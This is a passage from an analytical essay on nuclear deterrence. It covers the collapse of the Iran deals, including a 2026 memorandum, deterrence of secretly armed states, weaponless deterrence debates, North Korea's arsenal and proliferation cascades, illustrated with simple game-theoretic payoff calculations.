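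The incentive for the United States to keep the 2015 deal with Iran failed. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits and his own administration had certified its compliance twice in 2017. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) calls the deal effective and verifiable. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in stages, and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by April 2021.

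Trump and his supporters argued that the deal's main limits would expire, that it ignored missiles and armed groups abroad, and that documents Israel had taken from Tehran showed Iran had lied about its past work. The model gives some support to the argument about expiry, because a deterrer gains less from its concessions if the restraint they secure is temporary. But the administration also needed a better alternative. It expected sanctions to force Iran into a stricter agreement. They did not, and by 2021 Iran's breakout time was much shorter than when the deal was in force.

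The provision for restoring UN sanctions guarded against Iranian cheating, but Iran had no comparable protection against an American exit. The other parties could not make up for the lost trade because their companies feared American penalties. Britain, France and Germany used the provision in August 2025, and UN sanctions returned the next month. Iran, Russia and China say the restoration was invalid.

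### The memorandum of June 2026

Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) contains the text of the agreement that briefly halted the 2026 war. The agreement provided for an end to the fighting "on all fronts, including in Lebanon" and 60 days of talks on a final deal.

| Due at once or within 30 days | Left to the final deal |
|---|---|
| The United States lifts its naval blockade | The end of all sanctions |
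| The United States permits Iranian oil exports | A reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion |
| Iran lets commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz without charge for 60 days | What happens to Iran's enriched uranium, with dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision as the minimum |
| Iran leaves its nuclear programme as it is | Whether, and how much, Iran may enrich |

Iran also repeated its promise not to make or buy nuclear weapons. The text included no date for inspectors to return. American vice president JD Vance said after the first talks that inspections would be discussed within days. Iran's deputy foreign minister said that there was no plan for access to the bombed sites and that the final deal would settle the matter (both statements reported by Davenport). Trump had suggested a 15-year suspension of enrichment, and Iran wanted a shorter one.

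The two governments also disagreed about who had to act first. In *Trump, Pezeshkian Sign Deal Aimed At Ending Iran War*, an American official says Iran had conceded that it "wouldn't get any money unless they performed". But the agreement required waivers for oil exports immediately on signing, and made talks on the nuclear terms conditional on the United States starting to deliver its side. Iran could reasonably read this as a promise of relief before any nuclear concession.

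Both sides soon had complaints. By 23 June Iran was still charging ships for passage, apparently in breach of the memorandum, according to *The United States and Iran embark on a path*, an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW. Israel had not signed, and its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that it was not bound. It continued its operations in Lebanon. The United States and Iran exchanged attacks at the end of June, and again in July after Iran hit three commercial ships, according to Michigan Public's *Trump says ceasefire with Iran is 'over' as NATO summit wraps* (2026). On 8 July Trump declared the arrangement over. The deadline for a final deal passed on 17 August.

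The United States blames the deal's collapse on Iran's attacks on shipping, while Iran says Washington must show it is serious before talks can resume. The record supports part of each case. But the failure is weak evidence about whether a nuclear bargain could work, because the deal broke down over the strait and Lebanon before either side had to carry out a major nuclear concession. Israel's part also matters, because a state weighing a deal cares about the risk that it will end in an attack by anyone. A promise from one deterrer is worth much less if another is free to ignore it.

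Richard Nephew argues in The Washington Institute's *What the Next Iran Deal Can Learn from the JPOA* that the memorandum also tried to settle too much at once and was too vaguely worded. He helped to negotiate a smaller interim deal with Iran in 2013, which froze the most worrying parts of the programme in return for limited sanctions relief and held for the two years it took to negotiate the full agreement. He recommends that the next deal concentrate on the strait and on getting an accurate picture of Iran's nuclear programme.

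Small steps help because they limit what either side can gain by taking the other's concession and giving nothing back. Suppose each side loses 6 by making its full concession and gains 10 from the other's. If one side delivers everything first, the other can avoid losing 6 by defaulting. If they exchange concessions in ten equal steps, a side that defaults at one step avoids losing only 0.6 and puts the remaining steps at risk. The last step is still a problem because nothing follows it, so a lasting deal needs benefits that continue.

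Some steps are also easier to undo than others. The American blockade and the sanctions on oil sales were back by August, but Iran cannot take back what it tells inspectors about where its highly enriched uranium is. An enemy may then know where to strike, so the order of the steps matters more to Iran for this concession than for any other.

Iran now wants the United States to move first. Xinhua's *Iranian FM says Tehran ready for talks with U.S* (2026) describes a plan in which Washington would fulfil its commitments, including lifting recent sanctions, and Iran would reopen the strait and begin negotiations the next day. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said in November that Washington had not responded positively. *Trump's Saudi nuke agreement may prolong the Iran war*, published by Responsible Statecraft, an American magazine critical of the war, describes Trump as unwilling to lift the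 blockade even if Iran reopened the strait. If so, Iran gains nothing by reopening it. Threats of sanctions are also weaker when the target has no assurance that complying will bring relief.

The collapse may also have changed whom Washington would have to deal with. ISW's August *Iran Update* (2026), from an American institute that follows the war, judged that the memorandum's failure had weakened the Iranian officials who favoured concessions. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that political upheaval, including a change of leader, can make arms control possible. Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, allowed the memorandum, though he said he had a "different view" of what it should contain. On 5 December Araghchi still called the memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM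 says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), while an Iranian naval commander said the strait remained closed and promised to break the blockade.

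## Deterring a state that already has hidden bombs

If a sneak-out succeeds, the deterrer can seldom take the finished bomb away. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), nobody can force today's nuclear-armed states to give up their weapons, because their leaders believe that disarming unilaterally would ruin them politically. South Africa, the only country to have built its own bombs and then dismantled them, gave them up voluntarily. The deterrer can still try to stop a nuclear-armed state from using its weapons, or from threatening to use them to take what it wants.

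### The terms of peace

In the appendix to their two-stage model, Bas and Coe prove that no war happens once the suspect state has the bomb. The deterrer concedes what the armed state could get by fighting, which is 0.6 in the running example, and keeps 0.4, half its share before the other state had the bomb. It concedes because fighting would leave it with only 0.2 if a war still destroyed a fifth of the total.

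The proof assumes that everyone learns of the bomb at once, that each side knows what a war would be worth to the other, and that the balance of power never shifts again. Bas and Coe also exclude the case in which a state would get nothing from a war even with the bomb, because it would then have no reason to build one.

### A bomb that nobody knows about

A state that has cheated successfully may keep its bomb secret for a while. Suppose the deterrer believes there is a bomb with probability h. If it concedes 0.6 of what is in dispute, it is sure of peace and keeps 0.4. If it concedes only 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when there is no bomb, but when there is one, the state refuses, they fight, and the deterrer gets 0.2. The smaller offer is better for the deterrer unless h is above two-thirds. So when the deterrer thinks a bomb is unlikely, it makes an armed state the same offer as an unarmed one,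 and secrecy creates a risk of war that revealing the bomb would remove.

A secret bomb cannot coerce anybody because, as Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, violence has to be anticipated to change what others do. South Africa secretly built six bombs in the 1980s. It planned to reveal them privately to Western governments in an emergency, and to test one if that did not bring help. The emergency never came, and when de Klerk told the world about the bombs in 1993, South Africa had already dismantled them without their having deterred anyone.

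Suspicion can partly substitute for proof. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, writes that Israel has made its nuclear capability "a publicized secret". Israel's neighbours probably put h well above two-thirds, though Israel has never announced a test.

Even nuclear weapons that everyone knows about do not deter every attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Pakistan started the Kargil war with India in 1999. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* explains such attacks by the limited credibility of nuclear threats. A nuclear strike would also harm the country that launched it, so a threat to use one over distant islands is hard to believe. President Kennedy said in 1961 that he would threaten nuclear war only if the freedom of all Western Europe were at stake. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat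 of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) recounts two attacks from June 2025, when Iran fired missiles at Israel and Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks. The same limits apply to a new nuclear state's threats, which is some comfort to a country trying to deter it.

### Before the arsenal can survive an attack

Bas and Coe's proof treats the first bomb as a complete arsenal, but a state's first few weapons may sit in one or two places, and an enemy that knows where they are may be able to destroy them all. The temptation to attack is greatest just after the state builds its first bomb, and so is the chance that a mistake leads to the loss of a city.

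The table shows the chance that at least one bomb survives a surprise attack if the attacker has a 90 or 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others.

| Number of bombs | 90% chance of destroying each | 99% chance of destroying each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 15 | 79% | 14% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% |

In the running example, the deterrer loses 0.4 by living with the bomb. In this case, a raid also carries a loss of 0.05, and losing a city counts as a loss of 2, twice the whole value in dispute. If a surviving bomb is certain to be used in revenge, the raid is worthwhile only when the chance that any bomb survives is below about 15 per cent. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each bomb would strike a state with one bomb but not a state with two. With a 99 per cent chance, it would strike a state with up to 15.

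A government left with one bomb might not use it in revenge, because doing so would invite its own destruction. If the chance of revenge is only a quarter, the attacker with 90 per cent success would strike a state with up to four bombs. A state that expects such an attack has reason to use its few weapons first, or to let local commanders fire them without orders.

Washington Examiner's *Thinking the Unthinkable … Again*, an essay on the first Indian and Pakistani weapons, argues that very small arsenals are unstable for this reason. But the number of weapons matters less than the attacker's confidence that it has found them all. In October 1962 the American arsenal was ten times the size of the Soviet one, and only a handful of Soviet weapons were in Cuba. A 2008 commentary by RSIS, a Singapore institute, recalls that Kennedy still ruled out an air strike because he could not be certain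 of destroying every missile. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter in the 1950s, considered the same problem with the United States as the target. It warned that deterrence would take sustained effort, especially for forces based close to the enemy.

China went through this period under threat. Five years after its first test, it was fighting the Soviet Union on their border, and Soviet diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not strike, and China had time to build more weapons and hide them.

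### One cheater in a disarmed world

Long before North Korea or Iran had a nuclear programme, strategists asked what would happen if every country agreed to give up nuclear weapons and one secretly kept some. Schelling took up the question in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (1962), arguing that deterrence would continue after disarmament but would depend on how fast each state could make the weapons again.

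By 2009 he had grown more worried. He argued that it is more useful to ask how many weapons a country could make, and how soon, than whether it "has" the bomb. He compared this to Switzerland, which he said has not really got an army but could have one tomorrow. He said enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and only a whistle-blower would be likely to expose it. He thought any responsible government would keep some, because it would have to assume the others had.

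The writer Jonathan Schell saw the ability to rebuild weapons as the solution. In *The Abolition*, published as a book in 1984, he proposed what he called weaponless deterrence. In The New Republic's summary, countries would scrap their weapons but keep the knowledge, inspectors would watch for cheats, and missile defences would add some protection. Starting a nuclear war would then take weeks or months instead of minutes. No world police would enforce the ban. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, Schell relies instead on each country knowing that a breakdown "would be to no one's advantage".

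The strategist Herman Kahn disagreed with Schell. He thought hidden weapons would give their owner an extraordinary advantage over everyone else (Hudson Institute, *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*). Which of them is right depends on how long the advantage lasts.

Suppose two rivals have disarmed and share the pie equally, and one then reveals a few hidden bombs. The cheater can demand 0.9 of the pie until the other has rebuilt. Once both are armed, the split returns to half each, and each loses 0.05 a year to the expense and danger of being armed. If each round lasts one year, with the usual discounting, the cheater's overall gain is as follows:

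| Cheater's lead | Cheater's gain |
|---|---|
| 3 months | −0.038 |
| 1 year | −0.005 |
| 2 years | +0.036 |
| 5 years | +0.134 |

The cheater's lead is the time its rival needs to rebuild, minus any warning the rival has had. A state gains from cheating if its lead is longer than about 13 months. A rival that needs 18 months is exposed, but six months' warning from a whistle-blower would cut the lead to 12 months, leaving the cheater with nothing to gain. So far, this supports Schell's argument.

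However, the example assumes that the rival can finish rebuilding. The cheater might bomb the rival's laboratories, or threaten to, and keep its 0.9 for good. With a lead of only three months and no fear of revenge, a 9 per cent chance of stopping the rival is enough to make cheating worthwhile. If failure leads the rival to complete its bombs and retaliate, which the cheater counts as a loss of 2, the cheater needs an 84 per cent chance. (Both figures leave out moral and political reasons not to use nuclear weapons.) A few hidden bombs therefore give a large advantage over a country whose means of rebuilding are slow or easy to destroy, but almost none over one that could rebuild quickly in places the cheater cannot find.

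### The race to rebuild

The political scientist Charles Glaser objects that weaponless deterrence is dangerous even if nobody cheats. In a crisis, each state would fear that the other had started to rebuild, and finishing second could be disastrous. This is the stag hunt again, and with the earlier payoffs, a state whose cost of arming is 4 arms if it thinks the chance that its rival will arm is more than one in three. If a head start were worth less, so that being the only unarmed state meant a loss of 5 instead of 10, it would arm only if that chance exceeded three in four.

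Glaser's conditions for a stable disarmed world all reduce the value of a head start. States would have to rebuild slowly and at equal speed, inspectors would have to detect rebuilding quickly, and the means of rebuilding would have to survive an attack. He thinks these conditions would be exceedingly difficult to meet. Slow rebuilding also conflicts with the need to respond quickly to hidden bombs. It makes a race safer when no state has hidden bombs, but gives a cheater whose bombs are ready a longer lead.

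Schelling's 2009 essay suggests that the first state to win the race to rearm could use its weapons on its enemy's facilities, or demand surrender, and would consider this self-defence. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. He saw one hopeful possibility, that rivals might agree to rearm together, each to a small arsenal, under the inspections already in place.

Ford (2011), a former American official, adds an objection in *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?* to the idea that the ability to rebuild deters cheats at all. The threat that others would rebuild works on a state that worries only about their bombs, but a state that wants a bomb to hold off a stronger conventional army may accept a world in which everyone has rearmed. Pakistan and North Korea both fit the second description. Ford also doubts that the ability to rebuild would last. American laboratories struggled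 to remake some warhead parts after only some years without making them, and if skills decayed faster in one country than in another, the second would be ahead.

In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replies to Schelling that leaders can resist the urge to strike first, and that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to matter. Estimates of how much material could be hidden partly support the second claim. The arms control specialist Steve Fetter estimated in the 1990s that records of past production are uncertain by about 5 per cent. That is enough material for about 5,000 weapons for the United States and Russia, 100 for Britain, France or China, and five for Israel or India. Five bombs would not intimidate a country that could rebuild its own arsenal in a few months, but they might well intimidate a small neighbour that could not.

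Glaser considers the main difficulty political. Rivals would have to trust each other a great deal to disarm, and with that much trust their weapons would already be doing little harm. He prefers small arsenals that can survive an attack. A country with 200 such weapons has little to fear from a rival that reveals another ten.

### North Korea since 2006

North Korea is the only country that has joined the NPT, left it and tested a bomb. Its first test, in October 2006, was weak, with a yield below one kiloton. Bas and Coe infer from American intelligence that North Korea had probably had a bomb for about ten years by then, so it offers a rare comparison between a suspected bomb and a revealed one.

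In the running example, revealing the bomb should treble the state's share, from 0.2 to 0.6. North Korea's economic gains were far smaller. In 2007 the United States and its partners offered up to a million tonnes of fuel oil, or its equivalent, for disabling the Yongbyon plants, and in 2008 Washington removed the country from its list of sponsors of terrorism. But the 1994 agreement had promised two reactors and a regular supply of oil before North Korea had tested any bomb. After the tests of 2016 and 2017, the UN Security Council banned most North Korean exports, and their value fell by more than four-fifths in 2018. At the Hanoi summit in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon in return for lifting the main sanctions, and Donald Trump refused.

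It is easier to argue that the bomb has made North Korea safer. In 2017 Trump threatened the country with "fire and fury", and Kim replied that he had a nuclear button on his desk. Six months later the two met in Singapore, where Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea. Nobody has attacked North Korea, while Iran, which had no bomb, has suffered two wars since June 2025. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody attacked North Korea before its first nuclear test in 2006 either. It still has its alliance with China and the artillery that made an American raid too dangerous in 1994.

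It is just as hard to tell what others have deterred North Korea from doing. It has not invaded the South or used a nuclear weapon, but it had not invaded between 1953 and its first nuclear test either. In 2010 a torpedo sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and North Korean guns shelled Yeonpyeong island, killing four people. Those attacks are weak evidence that the bomb made its leaders bolder, because North Korean agents had killed far more people by blowing up an airliner in 1987. Washington had less success in deterring nuclear exports. On the day of the first test, George W. Bush warned that he would hold North Korea fully accountable for any transfer of nuclear material. North Korea was then helping Syria to build the reactor at al-Kibar, and it faced no visible punishment for that after Israel bombed the site.

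North Korea's vulnerable period is over. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, estimated that in January 2025 the country had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. Production has continued, so the total in late 2026 is probably higher. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 bombs would still have a 39 per cent chance of missing at least one. North Korea has also tested long-range solid-fuel missiles, which take less preparation to launch, although it has not shown that a warhead would survive a normal flight to the United States.

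A 2022 North Korean law orders an immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. South Korea plans to strike North Korean missiles if it believes a launch is imminent. Each plan is a sensible response to the other, but together they leave little time to find out whether an alarm is false.

### Waltz and Sagan

North Korea is relevant to an argument that began in 1981, when the political scientist Kenneth Waltz proposed that the spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. Waltz thought that any government able to hold on to power can see that a nuclear war would destroy it, and that a few weapons surviving a first strike are enough to make this obvious. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, published in The National Interest, he writes that those who like peace "should love nuclear weapons", and that peace has prevailed among the countries that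 have them. He expected abolition to bring back the danger of war, because some states would cheat and states would then rush to rearm.

Sagan answered that armed forces with their own habits and interests control nuclear weapons, rather than governments acting as single rational minds. Officers tend to favour preventive war and may neglect to hide or protect weapons unless civilians make them. Complicated systems also have accidents. New nuclear states often have weak civilian control and little money for safety devices.

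Kargil partly supports both of them. As Sagan feared, Pakistan's army planned the operation with little civilian scrutiny, a year after both countries had tested bombs. The war, like the Soviet–Chinese clashes of 1969, disproves the claim that nuclear states never fight each other. But India ordered its forces not to cross the line dividing Kashmir, and the war stayed small. In May 2025 India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for four days, deeper into each other's territory than in 1999, and then stopped.

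The absence of a nuclear war proves less than Waltz supposed. If the risk of one between India and Pakistan were 1 per cent a year, the chance of none in the 28 years since 1998 would be 75 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it would be 5 per cent. The record is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it is too short for us to distinguish a 1 per cent annual risk from no risk. Over a century, a 1 per cent annual risk would mean a 63 per cent chance of at least one nuclear war.

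### Whether others follow

A revealed bomb may also lead neighbours to build their own. In the first example of Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, every state arms once it is sure that its rival has. The share that arms falls to half if an alliance halves the loss from being the only unarmed state, and to one in five if states that arm in response also expect sanctions that lower their payoff by 3.

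Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, but there are nine in 2026. Some bombs did prompt others. The Soviet programme became urgent after Hiroshima, and India began to consider a weapon seriously after China's test. But one country's bomb explains less of the next country's decision than it appears to. Sagan's evidence on India points to domestic politics, and Pakistan started its programme in 1972, after losing a war and two years before India's first test.

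Twenty years after North Korea's first nuclear test, neither Japan nor South Korea has a known weapons programme, although polls have found about 70 per cent of South Koreans in favour of one. Both countries are allied with the United States, and both would lose a great deal of trade if they built nuclear weapons. In 2023 the United States gave South Korea a larger say in planning for nuclear war, and South Korea repeated its promise not to build its own weapons.

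A secret bomb doesn't alarm other states until they learn of it, so allies have a reason to help keep it secret. In 1969 Richard Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached an understanding that Israel would not test a nuclear weapon or announce that it had one. Egypt never built a nuclear weapon, though it had lost a war to Israel in 1967 and had good reason to suspect that Israel had the bomb.

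If Iran built a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would be the most likely country to follow. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that it would do so as soon as possible. No treaty commits the United States to defend Saudi Arabia with nuclear weapons, but in September 2025 the kingdom signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan, which is nuclear-armed. Neither government has said clearly whether the agreement covers nuclear weapons.
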